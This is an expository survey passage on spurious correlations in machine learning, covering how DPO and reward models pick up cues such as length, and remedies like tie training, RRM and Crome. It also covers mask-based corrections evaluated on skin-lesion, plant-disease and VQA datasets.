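A reward model is a network that gives a score $r(x, y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first response:

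$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. If one scores 2 points higher, the probability that a person prefers it is 88%. Training the reward model adjusts its scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A simpler method, best-of-N, generates several responses and returns the one that the reward model scores highest.

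Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It takes the reward to be the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the difference between their rewards is the margin:

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

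Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, which falls as the margin $m$ grows. As in ordinary training, neither method's loss distinguishes a core feature such as accuracy from a cue such as length.

### Why correct labels are not enough

A natural response would be to collect more comparisons and label them more carefully. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove that this may not work. Even if every label reflects true quality and the data are unlimited, DPO generally gives some weight to a cue that is linked to quality in the training data. Their proof makes two main assumptions:

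1. The model is log-linear. Apart from a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt, a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights.
2. Training changes the model only slightly, so margins stay well below 1.

With one core feature and one cue, the result is short enough to write out. Let $\Delta_c$ be the chosen response's core feature minus the rejected response's, and let $\Delta_s$ be the same difference for the cue. DPO then changes the weight on the cue by

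$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s^2] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s]^2}.$$

The first product in the numerator comes from the mean difference in the cue, which is higher on average in chosen responses. The second comes from the correlation between the cue and the core feature, which can shift weight to the cue even when the cue's mean difference is zero.

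Suppose the chosen response is always more accurate, by 2 points in half of the pairs and by 1 point in the other half. It is also one unit longer in 80% of pairs and one unit shorter in 20%, regardless of the gap in accuracy. The first training step changes the weights in proportion to the mean differences, 1.5 for accuracy and 0.6 for length. Further training corrects much of this, but not all. If $\beta$ is 1, the formula gives a final weight of 0.18 on length, compared with 1.14 on accuracy. (These weights produce larger margins than the approximation allows, so the example only illustrates the mechanism.)

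Length keeps some weight because, near the starting model, DPO is roughly a least-squares fit of every pair's margin to the same value. Weighting accuracy alone would give half of the pairs twice the margin of the others. Since the chosen response is usually longer, some weight on length makes the margins more equal.

If every gap in accuracy were the same, the two products would cancel and length would get no weight. Standard statistical theory also implies that DPO with unlimited data adds no weight to the cue if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the model's core features. The theorem matters when the core features don't predict people's choices exactly this way, which is surely the usual case.

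Giving weight to length does no harm as long as longer responses are better. When that correlation changes, Moya and colleagues divide the resulting error into two parts. One part comes from the limited sample and shrinks as developers collect more comparisons. The other comes from the weight on the cue, and more comparisons of the same kind do not remove it. In the X-ray example, the tag's log-odds would likewise stay at 2.20 even with a million X-rays.

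### Training on ties

Their remedy is tie training, which adds comparisons between equally good responses:

1. Collect pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in cues such as length or tone.
2. For each pair, pick the "chosen" response at random, or include the pair twice, once in each order.
3. Mix these pairs with the ordinary comparisons and train with the usual loss.

A random label may seem to teach the model nothing. But if a tie appears in both orders, with margin $m$ in one and $-m$ in the other, its average loss is

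$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big[p\,(1-p)\big], \qquad p = \sigma(m).$$

The second form uses the fact that $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$ add up to 1. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, so the loss is lowest when the margin is zero. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(m) - \sigma(-m)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right),$$

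which has the same sign as $m$, so training always moves the margin towards zero.

For example, suppose a model prefers the longer of two equally good responses by a margin of 2. The update pushes the margin up with a force of 0.12 when the label favors the longer response, and down with a force of 0.88 when it favors the shorter one. The average is a downward push of 0.38.

In a log-linear model, the two responses in a tie have the same core features, so the margin is $\beta\,\mathbf{w}_s \cdot \mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{d}$ lists their differences in each cue and $\mathbf{w}_s$ lists the weights on those cues. The gradient of the tie's loss with respect to those weights is

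$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)\mathbf{d},$$

and the gradient with respect to the core weights is zero. A tie therefore reduces reliance on the cues without directly changing the weight on quality. Developers still need ordinary comparisons, because ties give no information about which features make a response better.

Under further simplifying assumptions, Moya and colleagues calculate the minimum reduction in the weights on the cues. If the variance of cue differences is five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs, making ties 10% of the training data cuts the weights to at most 64% of their former size, and making ties 25% cuts them to at most 38%. In tests on linear models, the measured reductions matched the calculation.

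### A neural network and a choice of hotels

Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions of the proof, so the researchers tested whether the same pattern appears in them. They passed core and spurious features through a random nonlinear transformation, which hid the division between them, and trained a small network with DPO. When they reversed the link between cues and quality, the network chose the better option only about 25% of the time. That accuracy hardly changed as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%, but only with a large training set.

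They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, to recommend one of two hotels. A hotel's true value depended on features such as its price, distance and star rating. Other details, such as the age of the building, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, did not affect the value but were closely correlated with it in the training data. They compared ordinary DPO with two kinds of tie training, one using pairs with strongly contrasting cues and the other using pairs with little contrast.

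| Training | Same link as in training | No link | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Part of the gain from tie training could have come from having more examples, because the ties were added to the ordinary data. But both kinds of ties added the same amount of data, and training with high-contrast ties did 10 points better than training with the other kind when the link was reversed. The model probably still relied on the cues to some extent, because its accuracy was 9 points lower without the link than with it.

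This is encouraging, but the model is very small by current standards and the hotel profiles are synthetic. The test doesn't show whether tie training would reduce sycophancy or excessive length in a model trained on real human preferences.

### Judging quality instead of naming cues

Most of the earlier methods need an expert to identify the unwanted cue. Tie training instead needs the expert to judge whether two responses are equally good. A doctor could decide that two answers about a drug's side effects are equally accurate and useful without noticing that one has more bullet points. Training on the pair would still reduce the weight given to bullet points. Ties can therefore reduce reliance on cues that nobody has identified, if the tied responses differ in those cues.

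Moya and colleagues describe several ways to collect ties. If a team knows the cue, it can edit a response to change only that cue, which makes a counterfactual pair. If it only suspects some cues, such as length or style, it can vary each of them while keeping the content the same. Annotators can also mark two responses as equally good. Developers sometimes discard such pairs. Liu and colleagues report that the compilers of their 700,000 comparisons removed pairs with similar scores, where scores were available, because the labels were more likely to be wrong. Tie training could use these pairs because it doesn't require knowing which response is slightly better.

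One objection to training on ties is that the same cues may influence annotators when they judge two responses equal. Suppose annotators overrate long responses, so they call two responses equal when one is a unit longer but 0.2 points less accurate. The margin for this pair is zero when the weight on length is a fifth of the weight on accuracy. Training on many such ties would pull the model towards the annotators' bias, making it worse if it had previously relied on length less than they do.

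Tie training is meant to stop a model from learning the wrong lesson from correct comparisons, and the researchers accept that it can't correct errors that the best available judges share. But they argue that it can still help if the ties come from more careful judgements than the ordinary labels do. An annotator might glance at two programs and prefer the one with the confident explanation, while a programmer who ran both for an hour might find them equally good. Training on the programmer's ties would reduce the weight the model gives to confident explanations.

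They also argue against asking annotators to pick the better of two nearly equal responses. Cues are especially likely to affect such close decisions, so the more appealing response would win more than half the time, whereas random labels would favor neither. The argument is plausible, but the hotel experiment used a formula to calculate each hotel's value, so it doesn't test how well people judge ties.

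### Choosing which ties to use

Collecting and training on many ties takes effort, and some have almost no effect because the gradient is zero when the model already gives both responses the same reward. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues therefore train a model on ordinary comparisons, calculate its margin on every available tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary comparisons and the selected ties.

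They compared this with choosing ties at random. One task was a new version of the hotel problem with different data, so its figures can't be compared with those above. The other used real pairs of safe and unsafe responses. The researchers added blue diamond emojis to both, usually more to the safe one. The table gives accuracy when they reversed the link between the cues and the better response. Each model trained on 5,000 ordinary comparisons and had 2,000 ties available.

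| Model and task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, hotels | 27.2% | 62.6% | About 82% |
| Qwen3-4B, emojis | 63.4% | 71.1% | About 80% |

On hotels, the Llama model did better with 300 selected ties than with 750 random ones. Without any ties, its accuracy was only 30.5%. The Qwen results are less certain because they come from a single training run, but they suggest that selecting ties can also help a larger model from a different family.

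High accuracy on reversed cues can be misleading, because a model that had learned to penalize emojis would also do well. The researchers therefore also tested models on data where the cues carried no information. With 500 selected ties, the Llama model's accuracy on this data rose from 73.4% to 92.9% for hotels and from 71.1% to 81.3% for emojis. On the emoji task, however, accuracy on data with the original link fell from 96.1% to 92.6% with all 2,000 ties.

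Adding ties to a model that had already completed preference training was less effective than restarting the training with them. With all the ties, the Llama model reached 80.2% accuracy on reversed hotel cues after continued training, compared with 95.3% after a restart. The average squared margin between held-out hotel profiles of equal value, which measures how strongly a model distinguishes them, fell from 27.4 to 0.5 after a restart but rose to 32.8 after continued training. Correcting a finished model this way could therefore improve its accuracy while leaving it very sensitive to the cues.

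The method chooses among existing ties but doesn't create them. In both tasks, the researchers made the ties by changing a cue they already knew about, so the experiments don't test whether ties can remove unknown cues.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Liu and colleagues create extra comparisons without asking anyone to identify a cue or judge a tie. They reuse responses that were written for other prompts and label the new pairs by two rules:

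1. A response written for the prompt beats a response written for a different prompt, even if annotators had rejected the first response and chosen the second.
2. Two responses written for different prompts from the one shown count as a tie. The researchers call these neutral pairs.

If the prompt asks how to bake bread, a short answer about bread now beats a long, well-formatted answer about tax, so length and formatting become less useful for predicting the winner. The first rule assumes that rejected responses are still acceptable answers to their own prompts, which is usually reasonable when a language model wrote them.

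The researchers applied this to the 700,000 real comparisons, kept the new pairs that an ordinary reward model judged badly, and trained on 2.4 million pairs in total. The reward model was based on Gemma-2-9b-it, a model with about nine billion parameters. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better response, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant cues matter less in mathematics and programming.

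They then used each reward model to label responses for training a language model with DPO. The table shows how often the finished model's responses beat GPT-4's after an adjustment for length, and its score on conversations (MT-Bench). The table also includes ODIN, an earlier method that separates quality from length within the reward model.

| Reward model | Win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score | Average length in characters |
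|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 8.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without neutral pairs | 51.7% | 8.44 | 1,722 |

The correction made responses shorter and better. It also had a large effect when the reward model picked the best of 64 responses (best-of-N). The adjusted win rate was 62.8% with RRM and 40.5% with the ordinary reward model, which picked much longer responses.

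But the neutral pairs contributed little. Without them, the win rate was slightly lower and the MT-Bench score slightly higher. Most of the gain must have come from the other new pairs, so these results are only weak evidence for tie training on real preferences. ODIN did almost as well on the win rate and slightly better on MT-Bench, although it targets only length.

RRM's neutral pairs also differ from ties between equally good answers to the same prompt. *Selective Tie Learning* notes that responses to different prompts usually differ in their core features too, so the theory of tie training doesn't cover such pairs. For example, if the prompt is about baking bread, a correct answer about tax and an incorrect one are equally unhelpful. Training on that pair as a tie could reduce the weight on correctness as well as on length.

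Liu and colleagues also planted a cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added the phrase to some new responses and used each reward model to select the best of 8 or 64 responses. The ordinary model favoured responses with the phrase more strongly than RRM did. This is good evidence that the method can remove a cue without anyone identifying it.

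### Listing what makes a response good

Another approach is to list the features that should matter. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to list the qualities of a good answer to each question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. Their method, Crome, then creates two kinds of training pairs:

1. A language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities, while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the chosen response.
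2. The program pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them as a tie.

The first kind resembles the film reviews in Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, which editors rewrote to change the core feature and the label together. Such edits can introduce new cues. For example, making an explanation clearer may also make it longer, so the reward model could learn to prefer length. The second kind is meant to counter this by pairing the same two explanations with an unrelated question. The clearer explanation is then no more useful than the original, so the pair is labeled a tie, which discourages the model from rewarding the extra length.

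Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also made better choices in best-of-N tests on safety and mathematics. Crome needed no list of unwanted cues, but a language model chose the qualities and wrote the edits, so its mistakes about what makes an answer good could enter the training data. In a specialised field, an expert could check the list of qualities much more quickly than thousands of responses.

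### Methods aimed at particular cues

Some methods target length directly. Moya and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Kim, Oh and Lee that creates tie-like comparisons to reduce length bias. Targeting length is simpler than looking for every possible cue, but it doesn't address sycophancy or formatting unless they vary with length.

Other researchers change the training objective. Srivastava and colleagues cite a method that applies the maximum mean discrepancy penalty to reward models, but it requires developers to specify the unwanted factors in advance. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, address several cues together, including length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy. Their method, PRISM, learns group-invariant kernels, which are similarity scores that stay the same when the inputs are changed in certain ways. If one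 of these changes were making a response wordier, the extra words would not affect the score. Ye and colleagues report that PRISM made reward models more accurate on several kinds of unfamiliar tasks and that language models trained with these reward models relied less on shortcuts.

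## How much the corrections help when the data change

A correction is worth making if it improves the model's performance after the link between the flagged factor and the outcome has changed. Researchers test this by inserting a factor into the data, altering one already there, or collecting data from another place or time, and a good result means something different in each case.

A team could plant a factor in X-rays by stamping a letter on each image, so that the letter indicates the diagnosis in training but is random in testing. The team also has the images without the letter, so it can measure how well a model could do without the shortcut. But a stamped letter is usually easy to mask, and nothing else about the images changes.

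The team could alter an existing factor by painting a real hospital's tag out of the test images, or by testing only on images that lack it. This shows whether the predictions depend on the tag. However, any other shortcuts remain in the test images, and an edited image may not resemble anything a hospital would produce.

Testing on images from another hospital or a later year comes closest to real use. But the scanners, the patients and the rate of disease may all differ at once, which makes it hard to say how much of a gain or loss is due to the tag.

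### Mask-based methods on three datasets

Heo and colleagues compared the gradient penalty, CDEP and perturbation training on one planted factor and two real ones. The planted factor is in their version of Decoy-MNIST, where half of each training image reveals the digit. The first real factor is in images of healthy and diseased leaves, where the background reveals the label. The second is in skin-lesion images from the ISIC archive, where a coloured patch appears in about half of the benign images and none of the cancers.

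The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. For digits and leaves, each label is a group. For skin lesions, the groups are cancers, benign lesions with a patch, and benign lesions without a patch.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant disease | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
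| Perturbation, random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Perturbation, worst case | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Worst case and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The combination gained 85 points on the planted factor, 22 on the leaves and 12 on the skin lesions. The weak result for random noise on Decoy-MNIST fits the theory, which predicts that the method will work poorly when hundreds of flagged pixels all carry the same information.

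The Decoy-MNIST figures probably overstate how much the corrections help. Heo and colleagues chose each method's settings on validation images whose decoys pointed to the wrong digit, as they did in the test images. A hospital that has only its own X-rays can't do this. The figure for the gradient penalty is also unreliable. When the researchers varied the strength of the penalty in another set of runs, its worst-group accuracy never exceeded 36.2%.

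Some of the differences on real factors are small compared with the variation between runs. On skin lesions, the gradient penalty's score had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so its lead of 4.3 points over ordinary training is weak evidence that it helps. The combination's score varied much less (1.1 points), which makes its gain more convincing, but it took seven times as long to train as an ordinary model.

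Heo and colleagues also used about 600 photographs from six classes of Salient ImageNet, with masks for the regions that annotators had judged irrelevant. Accuracy was 96.4% with ordinary training, 88.3% with the gradient penalty and 94.6% with the combination. Adding noise to the irrelevant regions lowered these figures to 87.5%, 82.2% and 93.8%. The combined method made the model much less sensitive to those regions and only slightly less accurate without noise, whereas the gradient penalty gave lower accuracy than ordinary training even with noise. But only about a quarter of the photographs were used for testing, so one percentage point of accuracy is one or two images. The noise added in the test is also close to the changes that perturbation training makes to the masked regions.

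### Leaves on a nutrient gel

The leaf images come from Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. They cut discs from sugar beet leaves, some from plants infected with a fungus, and placed them on agar, a nutrient gel. They then took ordinary colour images and hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths.

A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% accuracy, which the researchers found suspicious for such a difficult task. Heatmaps showed that it recognised infected samples by the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under healthy and infected leaves did reflect light differently. A plant physiologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, and the researchers retrained the network with a gradient penalty applied to its last convolutional layer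 instead of to the pixels.

They had no test images free of the problem, so they replaced the background in the existing ones with a constant value for each wavelength. They tried both the average over the non-leaf parts of the training images and the average over the whole images.

| Background of the test images | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the areas outside the leaf | 81% | 87% |
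| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The correction helped with both replacement backgrounds, by 6 points with one and 32 with the other. Both remove the same clue about infection, so the difference must come from how the network reacts to an unfamiliar background. A farmer therefore cannot use either figure to predict how much the correction would help in a field.

Heo and colleagues also used the whole-image average. A network can therefore score better on their plant test by learning to ignore the background, even if it has not become better at recognising the disease. The test is still a useful check on whether the instruction worked, and they made it harder by adding noise to the background. With the strongest noise, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% for ordinary training, 34.8% for the gradient penalty and 50.8% for the combination. Even the best of these networks responded to the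 background.

The network that used the colour images was harder to correct. Schramowski and colleagues could not completely stop it from using the background, whatever settings they tried. They suggest that the disease shows up mainly at wavelengths that ordinary colour images don't record, so this network had less information about the disease to use instead.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed cancers

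The skin-lesion scores look different when Heo and colleagues break them down by group. The last column below is the unweighted average of the two groups without patches.

| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Cancer | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 99.0% | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CDEP | 98.9% | 72.1% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
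| Perturbation, worst case | 99.0% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Worst case and gradient penalty | 98.8% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

With the combined method, accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 69.6%, while accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 70.4%. Out of 100 patients in each group, about 14 fewer would get a false alarm and 9 more would have a cancer missed. The fall for cancers is uncertain, since the standard deviations were 6.6 and 4.1 points, but every correction in the table raised accuracy on benign lesions and lowered it on cancers.

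We should expect this when a model stops using the patch. Only benign lesions have patches, so an ordinary network can treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. It then detects more of the cancers but also misclassifies many benign lesions as cancer. A model that doesn't use the patch predicts cancer less often.

Most of the gain in worst-group accuracy on skin lesions comes from a better balance between two kinds of error. A doctor could get a similar trade by raising the threshold at which the model reports cancer. It matters more whether the model has become better at distinguishing cancers from benign lesions when neither has a patch. On that measure the combined method gained only 2.2 points, from 67.8% to 70.0%, which is too little to be sure of with three runs. In the X-ray example, by contrast, switching from the tag to the lung sign raises the same average for untagged patients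 from 50% to 80%, because the lung sign is so informative.

Heo and colleagues also painted over the patches in the benign images with a skin-like colour. Accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks given worst-case perturbation training, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for networks given certified training. Both results varied a great deal between runs, but drops this large suggest that the patch still influenced many predictions.

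### Three studies of the same skin archive

Rieger and colleagues, who developed CDEP, measured performance on patch-free images by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Ordinary training scored 0.87 and CDEP 0.89. The gain is small but well above the variation between runs. They also tried removing every image with a patch from the training data, which discards about half of the benign images. That scored 0.88, so anyone who can identify the patches can get about half of CDEP's gain by dropping those images.

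Rieger and colleagues found that the gradient penalty did much worse than ordinary training, scoring 0.75. Heo and colleagues found CDEP and the gradient penalty about equally good on skin lesions, and CDEP useless on their other two datasets. The setups were very different. Rieger and colleagues adjusted the last layers of VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet, and reported AUC and a related score. Heo and colleagues trained a small network from scratch and reported worst-group accuracy. Their Decoy-MNIST was also harder than the one on which CDEP had reached 97%, because the decoy filled half the image instead of one corner. Rieger and colleagues had too little computer memory to search widely for good gradient-penalty settings. Neither study shows that one method is better in general.

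A third comparison, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, tested six methods on skin lesions and on two datasets with planted grey squares, one of digits (Decoy MNIST) and one of clothing. Every method did well on Decoy MNIST, so the table gives the results for clothing, which is harder to classify. The skin-lesion test set excluded images with patches.

| Method | Clothing with decoys | Skin lesions |
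|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Gradient penalty on pixels | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Gradient-based penalty on the last convolutional layer | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Penalty using influence functions | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT (rewards attention to the right region) | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples (copies with the decoy randomised) | 87.7% | 87.5% |

A network trained on clothing without decoys reached 89.1%, so the best methods removed the planted shortcut almost entirely. None of the six methods improved accuracy on skin lesions. Overall accuracy could hide a trade-off between groups like the one Heo and colleagues found. The researchers also noticed that their corrected network responded to the dark corners of some images, which may be another shortcut that nobody had masked.

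In the planted tests, the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the decoys. Most of the methods could also repair a network that had already learned the shortcut, but CDEP and the influence-function penalty could not.

Correction also helped when the misleading clue was a word planted in text. Rieger and colleagues inserted "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones. An ordinary network trained on these reviews scored 56.6% on reviews without this link, and CDEP raised that to 75.4%. When the clue was "he" or "she", CDEP raised accuracy on sentences containing those words from 64.2% to 78.0%.

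### Whether the expert's knowledge does the work

A correction can raise accuracy without using the expert's input. A penalty may weaken every correlation, including the spurious one, just by stopping the model from fitting its training data so closely. Researchers can rule this out by repeating the experiment with meaningless annotations.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examines such corrections in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. These models often ignore the image and give the most common answer for that type of question. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this because the most common answers differ between training and testing. HINT and Self-Critical Reasoning, two methods that use human annotations of the image regions that matter for each answer, had improved accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8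 to 10 points.

Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with the annotations inverted, so that the irrelevant regions counted as important, and then with random annotations. The table shows the results for HINT. The last column gives results on VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing.

| Training | VQA-CPv2, training data | VQA-CPv2, test data | VQAv2, validation data |
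|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human annotations | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random regions | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| No annotations, scores pushed towards zero | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

Random regions helped as much as the ones people had chosen. For Self-Critical Reasoning, the results with human, irrelevant and random regions were all between 49.1% and 49.2%. The versions of each method were also right or wrong together on about 90% of the questions.

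Shrestha and colleagues think the methods work by making the model forget which answers were common in training. This helps when the common answers change and hurts when they don't, which matches the last column. To test the idea, they replaced the annotations with a much simpler penalty:

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(P, a) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P, \mathbf{0})$$

Here $P$ is the list of the model's scores for all possible answers, $a$ marks the correct ones, and BCE is a standard loss that measures the mismatch between the two. The second term pushes every score towards zero, even those of correct answers. It did as well as HINT when applied to only 1% of the training data (last row of the table).

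The human annotations did somewhat affect which regions the models relied on. The region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions more often with human annotations than with the others, but still for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with Self-Critical Reasoning.

One reply is that flawed data kept the annotations from helping as much as they could. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that the model's input lacks the relevant visual information for many training and test questions, so those questions can't teach or reveal proper use of the image. It also finds that matching objects to annotations by position alone marks too many as relevant. On the GQA dataset, this method marked 5.4 objects per question, compared with 2.6 when the match also depended on what the object was. Noisy annotations could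 explain why human annotations did no better than random ones, but not why random ones helped so much.

*Attention in Reasoning* (2022) found that models that learned more accurate attention also answered considerably better, though not in every case. This is evidence that looking in the right place can matter, but it supports the goal of these methods more than their particular gains on VQA-CPv2.

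The problem is less serious for masks that cover a specific artefact. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* repeated its Decoy MNIST test with masks that covered neither the digit nor the grey square. The gradient penalty then gained 3.3 points, compared with 19.9 with correct masks, so most of its benefit came from the information in the mask. CDEP gained 17.8 points with the arbitrary masks and 18.2 with the correct ones, so the information in the mask may not explain its gain there. On clothing images, correct masks helped CDEP more clearly (18.4 points, against 12.2 with arbitrary masks). In the bird-localisation experiment by Nagano and colleagues, penalising random pixels was worse than using no penalty.

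A control with arbitrary masks needs no further work from the expert. If arbitrary masks produce the same gain as the expert's masks, the team has probably found a useful way to limit overfitting and could skip the annotation.

### Better heatmaps without better predictions

When no suitable test data exist, developers may check heatmaps to see whether a correction has worked. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) examined whether models whose heatmaps highlight the right areas also perform better when the data change.

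The first experiment used synthetic images, and the network had to tell whether each contained one cross or two. In the training images, a small box in the bottom left or right corner also indicated the answer. In the test images, the box was in the opposite corner. A network trained in the ordinary way had an AUC of 0 on the test images, meaning that it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross images in the wrong order.

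Several corrections worked, including ActDiff, which shuffles the pixels outside the expert's mask and penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the shuffled and original images. The gradient penalty kept the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and performance never reached the best level. The trained networks whose heatmaps matched the crosses more closely also had higher AUCs.

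Even here, a network trained only on images with shuffled backgrounds was an exception. It learned to count the crosses and did well on the test images. But its heatmaps still highlighted the box, which it could not have learned from, so someone who judged the network by its heatmaps would have rejected a good model.

Viviano and colleagues changed how strongly a disease in medical images was linked to the imaging site or the angle of the X-ray. The corrections again improved performance when the link changed, but better heatmaps were not strongly related to better predictions. The researchers suggest that the cause of the failure may not always be in a particular part of the image. That is plausible for hospital data, since Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray. If so, a mask might improve performance for reasons that can't be seen from its shape.

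The skin-lesion results in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* show the opposite mismatch, since the last-layer penalty reduced the highlighted share of the patch from 35.2% to 0.9% but accuracy stayed at 88.4%. The heatmap came from the explanation method that the penalty used in training, so the network had learned to produce one that highlighted little of the patch. With LIME, an explanation method that none of the penalties used, the share fell only from 63.6% to 34.7%. A heatmap made with the penalised method is therefore especially poor evidence that a correction has worked.

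People may still find such heatmaps persuasive. In an online study with 106 participants, Schramowski and colleagues found that wrong explanations reduced trust in a simulated model even when its predictions were right. A correction that improves only the explanations could therefore lead people to trust a model more than its predictions justify.

### Other hospitals and later years

All three studies of skin lesions took their test images from the same archive as their training images, and the leaf images all came from one laboratory experiment. A clinic would need to test a corrected model on its own patients before using it.

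Some other corrections have been tested on data from another place, time or source, with modest results. Annotators' explanations added 1.5 percentage points on police stops in Brooklyn, and rewritten film reviews added 3.6 to 5.1 points for BERT on text from other sources. The EYE penalty did not improve on the lasso on a later year of hospital infections. The methods and tasks differ, so these results don't give a single estimate of how much a correction helps, but all the gains are far smaller than those on planted decoys.

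Outside tests also need enough cases to detect gains of this size. If a model detects 70% of the 39 pneumonia cases in Zech and colleagues' Indiana images, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points, so the test could easily miss an improvement of 5 points. Testing the corrected and uncorrected models on the same patients would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it.

The figures from the mask-based comparisons are also several years old, and most come from networks that are small by current standards. Heo and colleagues tested a small vision transformer, an attention-based design closer to today's large models, on Decoy-MNIST. Worst-case perturbation training raised worst-group accuracy from 8.1% to 37.4%, and adding a penalty on attention raised it only to 39.4%. Newer experiments use much stronger models, including GPT-5 to draw masks on knee X-rays and Qwen3-4B for tie training, but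 in those tests too the researchers planted the tags or emojis themselves.

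## When removing a factor makes the model worse

A hospital's tag harms a model's accuracy only where it no longer reliably predicts the disease. Suppose that at some future hospital the tag matches the diagnosis (present on the sick, absent on the healthy) for a share $q$ of patients. A model that follows the tag is right for that same share, and a model that uses only the lung sign is right for 80%. Removing the tag therefore improves accuracy when $q$ is below 0.8 and reduces it when $q$ is above 0.8. At the original hospital, where $q$ is 0.9, removing the tag lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points.

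The break-even point is slightly lower if doctors use the predicted probabilities instead of a yes-or-no prediction. The predictor that combines tag and sign has lower cross-entropy than one that uses only the sign when $q$ is above about 0.74.

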